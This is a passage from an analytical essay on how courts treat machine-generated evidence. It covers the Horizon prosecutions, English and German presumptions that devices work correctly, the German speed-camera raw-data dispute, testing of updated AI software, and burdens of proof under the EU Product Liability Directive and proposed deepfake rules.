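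The Court also found, by eleven votes to six, that Turkey had violated the ban on punishment without law, because Turkish judges had treated use of the app as automatic proof of the knowledge and intent that the offense requires. That objection would hold even if the data were flawless. A judge may similarly be tempted to treat the sounding of a drowsiness alarm as proof that the driver knew he was unfit to drive.

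About 8,500 similar applications were already waiting in Strasbourg, and the Court told Turkey to deal with the problem generally. Turkish courts have largely kept their position. In September 2024 the court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya, convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2025 the European Court found the same two violations in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*, which covered 239 more people. The European Court can order a state to pay compensation and call for a new trial, but it cannot quash a conviction. The right to test evidence therefore gives defendants little protection if the judges who must enforce it have already decided what the evidence proves.

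### Whose expert?

Access to a system helps a party only if they have an expert who can examine it. In Germany the court normally appoints that expert, or adopts the one the prosecutor chose during the investigation. The expert's report goes into the file, which both sides can read. The expert can spend weeks experimenting with a device if necessary, which is an advantage over explaining everything to a jury in an afternoon.

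Gless sets out three ways the defense can respond. It can bring its own expert to the hearing, but it has to deposit the expert's fee in advance, and the treasury refunds the fee only if the testimony proves useful. Before the trial, it can ask the court to obtain further expert evidence. At trial, it can ask for a second court-appointed expert. Gless considers this last option the most powerful, because an appeal court can review a refusal. However, the case law mostly concerns whether the judges knew enough to do without an expert, and seldom whether the first expert was right.

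Judges also tend to return to experts they know. A German reform commission reported in 2015 that in some fields courts depend on working regularly with experts whom they trust and who deliver quickly. That is understandable, but it means an expert's mistaken assumption can pass from case to case with nobody paid to question it.

American parties hire their own experts, who have a strong incentive to look for the other side's mistakes. A defense expert went through FST's code, for example. But experts are expensive. The Supreme Court held in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) that a poor defendant must have access to a psychiatrist when his sanity is seriously in question, but courts differ on how far that right extends to experts in other fields. Gless notes that judges hesitate to pay for an expert if they suspect the defense wants to distort the science. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert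 under Rule 706 but rarely do.

Gless proposes that inquisitorial and adversarial systems borrow each other's strengths. Inquisitorial systems would give the defense the means to attack machine evidence as a party. Adversarial systems would allow long testing outside the courtroom and put the results in a shared record. She draws on Roth's idea that both sides should get a chance to experiment with the machine before trial and, as far as trade secrets allow, access to its code and training data. An expert who took part would then report to the court.

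The German half of the exchange looks easier. The file already exists, and a legislature could add a right to have the system tested, and a budget for it, without changing the judge's free evaluation of the evidence. Judges would also find it easier to write their reasons if they had two informed opinions to choose between. The American half runs into *Crawford*, since the prosecution could not put a written test report before the jury unless the expert who ran the tests testified. That obstacle is smaller than it seems, because if that expert testifies and the defense's expert has attended the tests, the accused gets his confrontation and is better prepared for it than usual.

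In England, expert witnesses owe their first duty to the court rather than to the party who pays them. A criminal judge there can already direct the experts on both sides to meet before trial and list what they agree and disagree about. In cases that rely on DNA programs, the experts could use this meeting to settle the number of contributors and the threshold to test, then run both sides' assumptions through the same software.

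The proposal cannot ensure that experts are independent when the field is small. A court-appointed specialist in a commercial DNA program will often have trained with its vendor, and the Netherlands and New York examples show how closely developers, laboratories and expert opinion can overlap. A neutral expert should therefore not replace the defense's own expert. Neutral experts are most useful for running the tests that both sides have specified and recording all the results, including those that neither side wanted.

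In the drowsiness case, the court's engineer could run the retest of thirty trips with the accused driver rested, and the defense's engineer could choose ten of the routes and check the software version. If the manufacturer will not supply the version from the night of the collision, the engineers can report only on a different one, and the judges have to decide which side this should count against.

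## The presumption that the machine worked correctly

Courts often presume that a machine worked correctly until someone gives a reason to doubt it. English courts apply this presumption to computers in general. German courts do much the same for speed cameras, although their judges are otherwise free to believe or disbelieve any evidence. Both rules spare courts from examining the machine in every routine case. The German rule covers types of speed camera that a government laboratory has tested, but English prosecutors can rely on the presumption even for a computer that nobody outside the company running it has examined.

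### The English rule of 1984 and its repeal

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone offering a computer document in an English criminal case to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think it inaccurate because the computer had been used improperly. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document. Without this proof, the document was inadmissible.

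The courts made this requirement easier to satisfy than it sounds. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, a store detective had searched the till rolls and found no sale that matched the goods. She was not a computer expert, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted her evidence that the tills were working, since she knew them from daily use. Defendants also used the section to argue over trivial faults. In 1997 the same court ruled that a wrong clock in a breath tester did not let drivers escape drink-driving charges, because the clock had nothing to do with the alcohol reading.

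In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 without a replacement. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data, which the section did nothing to prevent. It also thought computers were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify, but that is a poor reason to trust them more. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

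From 2000 the courts fell back on an old common-law presumption that mechanical devices, such as traffic lights, were working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the result as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the opposing party shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it has to prove that it was working.

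A broken traffic light usually looks broken, but a software fault may appear only when two rare events coincide, and its result looks like any other number. Mason (2025), a barrister and co-author of a textbook on electronic evidence, argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the Commission went wrong by reasoning from simple breath testers. Mason would limit the presumption to kinds of instruments that courts have recognized as generally trustworthy. Breath testers are also unrepresentative because English police can use an evidential one only if the government has approved its type. The Commission therefore extended its confidence in checked machines to machines that nobody had checked.

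### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, a conventional accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that involved no AI. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the contract generally required the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to repay the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. It brought these cases itself, as anyone in England can, so the supposed victim investigated the crime and decided what evidence to disclose.

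Biles (2025) puts the number of Horizon prosecutions at more than 700 in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, while Dillon puts it at over 900 in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*. The lower number roughly matches the cases the Post Office brought itself, and the higher one includes those brought by other prosecutors.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 on a charge of stealing about £74,000. She blamed Horizon, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of its data. The prosecution told the jury that thousands of branches used the system successfully. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison. In the weeks before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that corrupted the accounts of several dozen other branches, but the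 jury did not hear about it.

In December 2019 the High Court found, in a civil claim by 555 sub-postmasters, that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. By early 2024 the courts had quashed only about a hundred, so Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

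That statute did not cover cases brought by the government department responsible for benefits. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported that the department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office, and that reviews of those cases were moving slowly.

### Why sub-postmasters could not rebut the presumption

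Mason stresses that the presumption is only evidential, so a defendant should only need to raise some doubt about the system to displace it. It was never supposed to make defendants prove their innocence. But a sub-postmaster who tried to raise that doubt faced a different obstacle at each stage of the case.

Sub-postmasters could see a shortfall in their branch accounts but not what had caused it. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the Post Office helpline's instructions. She knew something was wrong but could not say which line of the accounts was false. The helpline told many callers that nobody else was having such problems, so people with the same complaint did not find one another for years.

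To identify the fault, she would have needed Fujitsu's log of known errors and its detailed archive of each branch's transactions. Sub-postmasters had no direct access to either. The Post Office could request archive data, but its contract covered a limited number of requests a year and it paid for any beyond that, so it had a financial reason to make few requests.

A defendant could apply to the court for the records. Mason writes that judges frequently confuse the presumption with the rules on disclosure, and turn down requests on procedural grounds or because of the claimed cost. To get the error log, a defendant had to explain which error she was looking for, but she needed the log to find that out. Martell Chubbs faced the same problem when he asked a California court for TrueAllele's source code.

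Misra's expert, a computer scientist, could suggest ways Horizon might have failed but lacked the records to test most of them. The prosecution's expert was a Fujitsu engineer who had helped design the system. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that this engineer had known of bugs and failed to mention them in his evidence to the courts. The Post Office did not tell Misra this for years.

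The remaining argument was that a system used in thousands of branches must be sound. Suppose a fault created a false shortfall in only one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts. About 12,000 branches produce 144,000 accounts a year, so the fault would create about 14 false shortfalls a year and more than 200 in fifteen years. A witness could truthfully say that Horizon's accounts were right 99.99 percent of the time. But the Post Office chose whom to prosecute from the people whose accounts showed a shortfall, and that group included everyone with a false one. If thefts of similar size were also rare, a large share of the defendants would be innocent.

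Many defendants never faced a jury. The Post Office often charged sub-postmasters with theft, then dropped that charge if they pleaded guilty to false accounting for signing accounts that did not match the cash. Hamilton accepted such an offer because she feared prison. A guilty plea ended the case without anyone examining Horizon, and each conviction made the system seem more reliable.

It is hard to say how much of the Post Office scandal the presumption caused. Mason cites the lawyer Graham Smith's observation that, outside road traffic cases, parties explicitly rely on it in almost no reported decisions. But Mason thinks the prosecuting barrister used it against Misra. Others see the scandal mainly as a failure of disclosure, since existing law obliged the Post Office to hand over information it had about bugs.

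Section 69 might not have protected Misra either. Under *Shephard*, someone familiar with the system could testify that it was working properly, and Fujitsu's standard witness statements still said so after the repeal, in words close to those of the old section. But the old rule required the prosecution to call that witness unless the defense agreed otherwise, and the defense could then ask how the witness knew. Under the presumption, the prosecution need not address whether the system worked until the defendant produces evidence that it didn't, and the prosecution's own side holds that evidence.

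### The 2025 call for evidence

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still suitable for modern prosecutions, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. The consultation closed on April 15, 2025.

The ministry did not want to bring back section 69, which could now cover every text message and email chain. It proposed to reform the rules only for evidence that software generates. Its examples were accounting programs such as Horizon, software that detects fraud or plagiarism, and automatic reports built from entries in hospital staff's handheld devices. The presumption would stay for evidence that a device merely captures or records, in which the ministry included messages, photographs, video footage, breathalyser readouts and reports of the data extracted from a phone.

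This line is close to the distinction between raw recordings and evaluative data, and it sorts some items well. A face match or a drowsiness alert would fall under the reform, while security footage would not. But a breathalyser calculates its result from sensor readings rather than simply recording it, and the Alcotest review found thousands of errors in the code that did the calculation. The good reason to treat breathalysers more leniently is that the government approves each type.

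Mason objects to the other exclusions too. Phone extraction reports depend on forensic software that has its own bugs, and a message reaches the court through several systems that all have to work. He thinks such items can't and shouldn't be separated from the software around them. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on probabilistic systems in policing, also wanted the law to single out "software-generated digital evidence". Its proposal would grade systems by complexity, from rule-based and regulated systems, through semi-automated tools, to complex probabilistic AI. Judges could then demand more proof for a neural network than for a spreadsheet, though complexity is an imperfect guide, because Horizon's calculations were mostly simple sums.

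Prosecutors would bear most of the burden of change. EMM Legal's *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* suggests that reform could bring one of the biggest changes to their obligations in a generation, and its title reflects the worry that an exceptional scandal will produce a rule that is unworkable in ordinary cases. The ministry was also concerned about high-volume prosecutions, such as driving offenses. Mason's answer is a two-stage procedure in which the parties would first agree on which electronic evidence is undisputed, such as most emails, and courts would order technical disclosure and expert evaluation only for the rest. A regularly updated code of practice would set out what has to be disclosed.

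That would deal with the volume problem, because few people dispute their own text messages. It would work less well for defendants without a lawyer, who may not know there is anything to dispute.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the ministry wanted a reform that would still work as AI spreads. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent change and cited revelations that the court service itself had covered up a software bug that made evidence go missing or appear lost.

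The ministry promised to summarize the responses "in due course". That promise was still on the consultation page more than a year and a half after the consultation closed. The government that opened the consultation left office in 2026, and the presumption remains the law.

### Germany's standardized measurement procedure

The German rule grew out of traffic fines, where courts face large numbers of nearly identical cases. Two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) established it. One of them, *BGH 4 StR 627/92* (1993), held that when there is no credible confession, a trial court's judgment need only name the method used to measure the speed and state the speed after a deduction for tolerance. It does not have to explain how the device works.

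In *BGH 4 StR 24/97* (1997), a case about laser speed guns, Germany's Federal Court of Justice defined a standardized measurement procedure as one in which norms fix the conditions for using the technique and the way it runs, so that "under the same conditions the same results are to be expected". Judges have to check the reliability of such a measurement only if there are concrete signs of an error. *Einzelaspekte zum Recht auf Herausgabe von Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen* (2020), by the German parliament's research service, reports that lawyers describe this as a presumption of correctness.

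A camera must pass several checks before courts presume that its reading is right. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national measurement institute, tests a sample of the camera type and approves its design. The calibration authorities then check each individual camera, normally once a year. Whenever the camera is used, trained staff must set it up and run the preliminary tests exactly as the approval and the manual require. If they skip a step, the court can no longer assume that the reading is right and will usually need an expert to examine it.

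The court then deducts a tolerance of 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3 percent from higher ones. This allows for the small errors in any measurement, but it does not protect the driver from large ones, such as a camera assigning one car's speed to another.

A driver who merely insists that he was going slower does not trigger further inquiry. He has to identify a specific fault, such as a broken calibration seal or a photograph that shows the car outside the measuring zone. If he asks for an expert without naming one, the judge can refuse. Judges can reject requests for evidence more freely in these cases than in criminal trials, because the law on fines lets them turn down evidence they consider unnecessary for finding the truth.

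Under free evaluation of evidence, judges form their own conviction, but a judge who has 40 speeding cases in a week has no time to assess the laser optics. The doctrine lets the judge adopt the PTB's conclusion instead and makes it nearly impossible to overturn the judgment on that ground.

### The dispute over raw data

Drivers looking for a concrete fault want the raw data from which the camera calculated their speed. In this dispute, raw data means the digital readings that go into the final calculation after the device has filtered and checked them. An expert who had them could repeat the calculation, or notice that some came from a different vehicle. But as far as the Saarland appeal court could tell in 2025, no approved speed camera in Germany stores them. The court's press release appears in *Verkehrsjurist* (2025), a legal newsletter from the German motoring club ACE.

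In 2018 the constitutional court of Saarland, a small German state on the French border, held that a driver's right to a fair trial includes access to the measurement data, even if they are not in the case file. The court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, went further in 2019. In that case, a Traffistar S 350 camera had recorded a driver at 27 km/h over the limit, and he faced a €100 fine. His lawyer asked for an expert to confirm that nobody could check the measurement afterwards. The local court refused because it did not think the point mattered.

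On July 5, 2019, the constitutional court set the conviction aside. It reasoned that a trial is unfair if a driver challenges a measurement and nobody can examine it because the device has discarded the data. The ruling did not depend on any sign that the camera was wrong. After that, Saarland courts could not convict a driver based on such a measurement alone if the driver objected to it.

Courts elsewhere in Germany disagreed. The Bavarian high court held in December 2019 that the right to a fair trial did not even entitle drivers to data outside the file, because they could request evidence and question experts in court. The Federal Constitutional Court resolved half of this disagreement on November 12, 2020, a day after the parliamentary researchers finished their account of it.

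That court accepted the standardized procedure as a sensible way to handle mass offenses. But it reasoned that a driver who must point to a concrete fault must also have the chance to look for one, so he may see relevant material that the authorities hold outside the file. He has to ask early, name what he wants, and be able to connect it to the accusation. English law did not pair its presumption with such a right of access in the Horizon cases, where defendants depended on the prosecutor's view of what was relevant.

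The ruling left open what happens when there are no data to see. A driver from the Göttingen area raised that question in the same court. He had been fined €70 for driving 22 km/h over the limit, and the camera, a Leivtec XV3, had not kept its raw data. In June 2023 the court declined to take up his complaint. It found he had not shown why a right to see existing material should oblige the state to create or preserve evidence that might help him.

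In March 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court (Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW 2025) dealt with the case of another driver whose local court had refused to follow Saarland. The local judge had written that a measurement remains usable even if nobody can later retrace it in every detail, and called this the prevailing view. A month later, the Saarland appeal court noted that constitutional and higher courts in the other states had rejected the Saarland position without exception.

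By then, readings from the same camera could lead to a conviction in one state but not in another. A state's constitutional court binds only the courts of that state, even on a question of federal law, and its ruling stands unless a federal court decides otherwise. On April 10, 2025, the Saarland appeal court therefore asked the Federal Court of Justice whether speed readings are unusable as evidence when the device has not stored its raw data.

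The Federal Court of Justice ruled on July 2, 2026, that they are usable. AUTO BILD's *Blitzer-Reform! Dieses Argument zieht vor Gericht nicht mehr* told motorists that the argument would no longer work. On August 21 the Saarland appeal court applied the ruling and held that the 2019 decision no longer bound the state's courts.

According to *OWi I* (Burhoff, 2026), a series of posts on traffic law, the Federal Court reasoned that the state has no duty to create new evidence. Detlef Burhoff, a retired appeal judge who now practices as a lawyer, thinks this misses the point. He argues that drivers only wanted the measurement to remain checkable, which was the condition on which the Federal Constitutional Court had accepted the shortcut. He adds that makers discard the data without technical need.

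Burhoff has the better argument on principle, because a right to look for faults is of little use if the device deletes the data that would reveal them. But the Saarland remedy was severe. If courts had applied it across Germany, it would have undermined almost every contested speed measurement, including the great majority that were correct. Lawmakers could make data storage a condition of approving any new type of camera, which would give drivers the data without letting thousands of them off in the meantime.

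Some courts have since read the right of access narrowly. In July 2026 the Saarland appeal court held that a driver was not entitled to the Tuff-Viewer, software for opening the measurement files of some cameras. Burhoff's November 2026 *OWi I* post reports that in October a Cologne court denied another driver the full series of measurements from the same session and the digital key to the files. The Cologne court accepted that drivers may in principle demand material from outside the case file, but did not think this right covered what the driver had asked for.

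The series can partly replace the missing raw data. If the camera recorded several implausible speeds that morning, an expert may suspect that it was badly aligned, which one driver's photograph would not reveal. Horizon's faults also became visible only when people compared branches. A rule that limits each defendant to his own data hides errors that recur across cases.

### What lies behind the belief

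| | English presumption | German speed-camera rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Computers in general | Approved, calibrated and correctly operated devices |
| Testing before trial | None required | National institute tests the type, and calibration authorities test each device |
| Allowance for error | None | 3 km/h or 3 percent |
| What the opponent must show | That the system may have been faulty | A concrete sign of a measuring error |
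| Access to data | Ordinary criminal disclosure | Stored data outside the file, on an early and specific request |

The German driver formally faces the harder test, because a general doubt is not enough, but he is still better off than the sub-postmasters were. An independent laboratory has already investigated the doubt he would like to raise about the camera type, and he risks a fine and perhaps a short driving ban. English courts sent sub-postmasters to prison on the output of a system that had passed no outside test of its fitness as evidence.

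England requires government type approval for speed cameras and breath testers. English law therefore requires independent testing of the machine behind a speeding fine, but not of the accounting system behind a theft conviction. This difference is probably accidental, since Parliament wrote the rules for devices that police bought to gather evidence, while Horizon was an accounting system that only later came to be used as evidence.

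Approval can also miss faults. The Leivtec XV3, the camera in the Göttingen case, had been in use for about a decade when independent experts found that it could give wrong speeds under certain conditions. In March 2021 its manufacturer asked police to stop using it. The PTB's own tests confirmed that the errors could exceed the permitted limits, and several appeal courts stopped treating the camera's readings as standardized. Nothing suggests that the Göttingen driver's reading was wrong, but his fine relied on an approval that had missed these errors.

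The Leivtec affair supports both sides of the raw-data dispute. Outsiders could get hold of a camera, so they found the fault by testing it, without any stored data from the affected cases. But drivers the camera had already caught had no data to show whether it had misjudged them. German courts only had to withdraw the camera's special status to deal with future cases, whereas English courts acknowledged that Horizon could not be trusted only after a civil suit by 555 people that took years.

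### Could type approval work for software that keeps changing?

The German definition requires the same results under the same conditions, which is a test of consistency. A fully trained network can easily pass, since it normally gives the same score each time it receives the same picture. A speed camera that always read 10 km/h too high would also pass. Calibration rules out that error by comparing the camera's readings with a known speed.

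Speed has an agreed unit, and anyone with a measured stretch of road and a good clock can check it, but nothing similar exists for drowsiness. Testers could keep volunteers awake and record their brain activity, but they would still have to choose when a tired person counts as drowsy. Face recognition is easier to test, because testers know who is in each picture. DNA programs fall in between, because a laboratory can test for false links but can't check whether a likelihood ratio is exactly right. Approval for these systems would have to specify the test conditions, such as the quality of the image or the number of contributors to the DNA sample, just as a speed camera's approval specifies the angle at which police must set it up.

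Updates create a more practical difficulty because approval covers only one version, and German law ends a camera's calibration early if somebody alters it in a way that affects the measurement. These rules work for a device whose software changes every few years, but they also tempt operators to keep old software. Burhoff's October 2026 *OWi I* post describes a September 2026 case in which a court in Landstuhl convicted a driver of following too closely, based on a measurement from a system still running an older version. Measurements from an old version that has passed its tests can be better evidence than those from a new one that has not, but only if the update was not meant to fix a measuring fault.

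Face recognition improves so quickly that if courts accepted only a version approved years ago, they would convict and acquit people on the basis of outdated software. But repeating the full tests for each monthly update would be too expensive, since it takes tens of thousands of tests to prove a very low error rate.

Comparing the two versions takes less work. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the approved version is wrong too or the two give different answers. The new version's error rate therefore cannot exceed the approved version's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose tests put the approved version's error rate below 1 in 1,000, and the new version gives the same answers on 3,000 further cases. The rate of disagreement is then also below about 1 in 1,000, so the new version's error rate is below about 2 in 1,000. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so the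 combined bound holds with at least 90 percent confidence.

Testers don't need to know the right answers for this comparison, so they can use ordinary casework instead of specially prepared samples. An approval body could run it overnight and examine only the cases in which the versions disagree. It would have to keep the test cases secret, because a developer who knew them could make an update behave well only on those cases. The allowance also adds up. After ten updates, each compared only with its predecessor, the bound would be about 11 in 1,000, so the laboratory would need to repeat the full tests periodically. An update that improves the system will disagree with the old version more often, and testers would then have to determine which version was right.

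Regulators have begun to approve changes to AI systems in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan describing what they will change and how they will test it. Once the agency approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. Neither regime was designed for legal evidence, but a court could use the same documents to check whether the version in its case fell within the approved plan.

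Makers could also separate the part of the software that produces the evidence from everything else. European measurement authorities already accept this for instruments such as fuel pumps, whose makers may change the display while the measuring code stays sealed. A car maker could likewise update the navigation screen every month without touching the drowsiness detector. This separation is hard with a single large network, because training it for a new task can change its answers on old ones.

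Any of this can help in court only if the output includes a record of the version that produced it and the maker keeps a working copy of that version. A judge could then presume that the version worked correctly on the type of input it was tested on, in a laboratory that had checked its own installation. A device that keeps changing itself after delivery, like the BMW in the imagined cross-examination, could qualify only if it logged each change or if the maker switched off its learning.

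## Who carries the burden of proof when the system cannot be checked

If nobody can check a system, neither side can prove much about it, and the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof. The legal burden determines who loses a point that remains unsettled. An evidential burden only requires a party to produce enough evidence to make a point worth arguing about, which the other side must then answer. English law's presumption that computers work properly puts an evidential burden on whoever disputes it, and most of the sub-postmasters prosecuted over Horizon could not meet even that.

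Suppose a woman reports that burglars took €18,000 worth of jewelry and electronics from her apartment. Her insurer uses an outside vendor's software to score every claim from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud, and hers scores 94. The insurer refuses to pay, and prosecutors charge her with fraud. The vendor says its software flags 90 percent of false claims and only 1 percent of honest ones, but keeps the software and the tests secret. The jury acquits her, and when she sues the insurer for the money, the insurer uses the same score as evidence in its defense.

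If one claim in fifty is fraudulent and the software flags 1 percent of honest claims, as the vendor says, a flagged claim has about a 65 percent chance of being fraudulent. If the software flags 5 percent of honest claims, the chance is only 27 percent. Nobody outside the company can tell which rate is correct, so the court needs a rule on who must prove it.

### Four ways to place the burden

| Rule | What it rewards | When it fails |
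|---|---|---|
| The party offering the output must prove that the system is reliable | Testing the system before any dispute | The party cannot get the vendor to cooperate |
| The opponent must prove that the system is unreliable | Secrecy | The opponent cannot examine the system |
| The offering party must prove reliability once the opponent shows a reason for doubt | Looking for faults | Only the vendor's records would reveal the fault |
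| The party holding the information loses the point if it refuses to disclose it | Disclosure | The records no longer exist |

In American federal courts, the party offering evidence must show that it is admissible, though the rules do not state this clearly. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules unanimously recommended publishing an amendment that would write this burden into Rule 104(a). Once the judge has admitted an AI system's output, the opponent in practice has to persuade the jury to discount it.

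German speed-camera cases follow the third rule, because a driver who points to a specific fault can force the court to examine the measurement. The fourth rule is less familiar in evidence law, and its most developed version comes from European law on dangerous products.

### Disclose or face a presumption

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It now counts software as a product. The EU revised the directive partly because injured people struggled to gather evidence about increasingly complex products, according to the reasons reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

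Suppose a robot lawnmower runs over a child's foot, and her parents suspect that its software mistook her for grass. Article 10 ordinarily requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the manufacturer has the test results and error reports. Under Article 9, parents who present enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form.

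If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the lawnmower was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the parents show that the lawnmower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Once the parents have established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury.

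Even if a manufacturer discloses everything, a claimant might still be unable to explain why a neural network failed to recognize a child. In such cases, Article 10(4) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to establish that the difficulty is excessive. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

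A refusal to disclose does not by itself prove much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 disputed products are defective. If makers of defective products refuse disclosure 80 percent of the time, and makers of sound ones refuse 20 percent of the time to protect their secrets, 80 refusals will involve defective products and 180 will involve sound ones. Only 31 percent of refusals would involve a defect, so a presumption of defect would usually be wrong.

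But the presumption also changes what companies do. A company with a sound product has a strong reason to show its test results, while a company with a bad one may expect to lose either way. If refusals over sound products fell to 2 percent, there would be 18 of them against the same 80 refusals over bad products, and the presumption would be right 82 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that the rule can be justified by its effect on disclosure even where a refusal would otherwise be weak evidence.

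The disclosure mechanism is weaker when records are missing, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that a defendant may have to compile or classify what it has. But it cannot compile sensor readings that the car discarded, and a company that never stored them has not refused to disclose them. An injured person could still try Article 10(4), but would need some other evidence that a defect was likely.

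The directive governs civil claims for harm caused by products, not criminal trials, and it does not address whether a court should believe a machine's output. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, so the woman with the fraud score could not use it to recover her unpaid claim. It is still a useful model for evidence law, because it allows a court to decide a case about a system that nobody can explain, and it puts the consequences of secrecy on the company that chose it.

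### Four days before the deadline

Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from December 9. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

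If a state misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to court, but a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, so for several years many injured people will be suing over products that the old law covers.

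Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their national versions of the test in Article 10(4). This may make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumptions. The directive generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so courts may have to decide whether the change is allowed.

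In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed a breach of duty if a company refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

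Even the withdrawn proposal might not have helped the woman in the example. Its disclosure power covered only systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes software for detecting financial fraud.

### Alleged deepfakes

The American working draft of Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or documents fabricated with AI. Currently, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, such as testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice.

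The draft would shift the burden in two steps. Suppose a father in a custody case offers a voicemail in which the mother threatens him, and she says it is fake. She would first have to present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", such as phone records showing that she made no call at that time. He would then have to convince the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. The original file on his phone might be enough. Testimony from a friend who recognizes the mother's voice ordinarily would not be, because a good deepfake would fool the friend.

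The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wants an initial showing because forgery is easy to allege. If a bare claim were enough, any party could force the other to prove the authenticity of every photograph and video in the case. People caught on genuine recordings would benefit most. Scholars call this the liar's dividend, meaning that the more the public knows about deepfakes, the easier it is to dismiss real evidence as fake. The Committee justifies the higher standard at the second step by noting that deepfakes are now cheap for anyone to make and harder for jurors to detect.

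Canadian judges have received similar advice without a formal shift of burden. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that, under the Council's guidance, a challenger should point to something specific, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a motive for forgery. It cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

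The initial showing is fair to the mother because she knows whether she left the message and can get her phone records. The insurance customer knows that her claim is honest, but she has no similar way to learn why she got her score. If a judge required her to produce evidence of a fault in the software before the vendor had to reveal anything, she would face the same obstacle as the defendants who had to say what was wrong with source code they had not seen. A rule modeled on 901(c) therefore needs to require a smaller initial showing when the evidence comes from a secret system, or give the challenger a right to disclosure before she has to make that showing.

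The Committee does not plan to adopt the draft soon, but it wants to have the text ready in case deepfakes become common in court.

### The fraud score in the criminal trial

Suppose the prosecution's other evidence is a neighbor who thinks she saw the woman carry a television to her car the day before the reported burglary, and that this testimony is 20 times more likely if the claim was false than if it was true. With the vendor's figure of 1 percent, the chance of fraud is then about 97 percent. If the figure is 5 percent instead, the chance is 88 percent. A jury might convict at 97 percent and should acquit at 88 percent, so the verdict could depend on a figure that only the vendor has checked.

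If the accused had to prove the software unreliable, she would almost certainly fail, and the jury would rely on the vendor's figure. The presumption of innocence rules out putting that burden on her. The prosecution has to prove each element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt, and accepting the score means, in substance, accepting that she made a false claim, which is the crime itself. Requiring the jury to accept the score unless she disproves it comes close to requiring her to prove her innocence.

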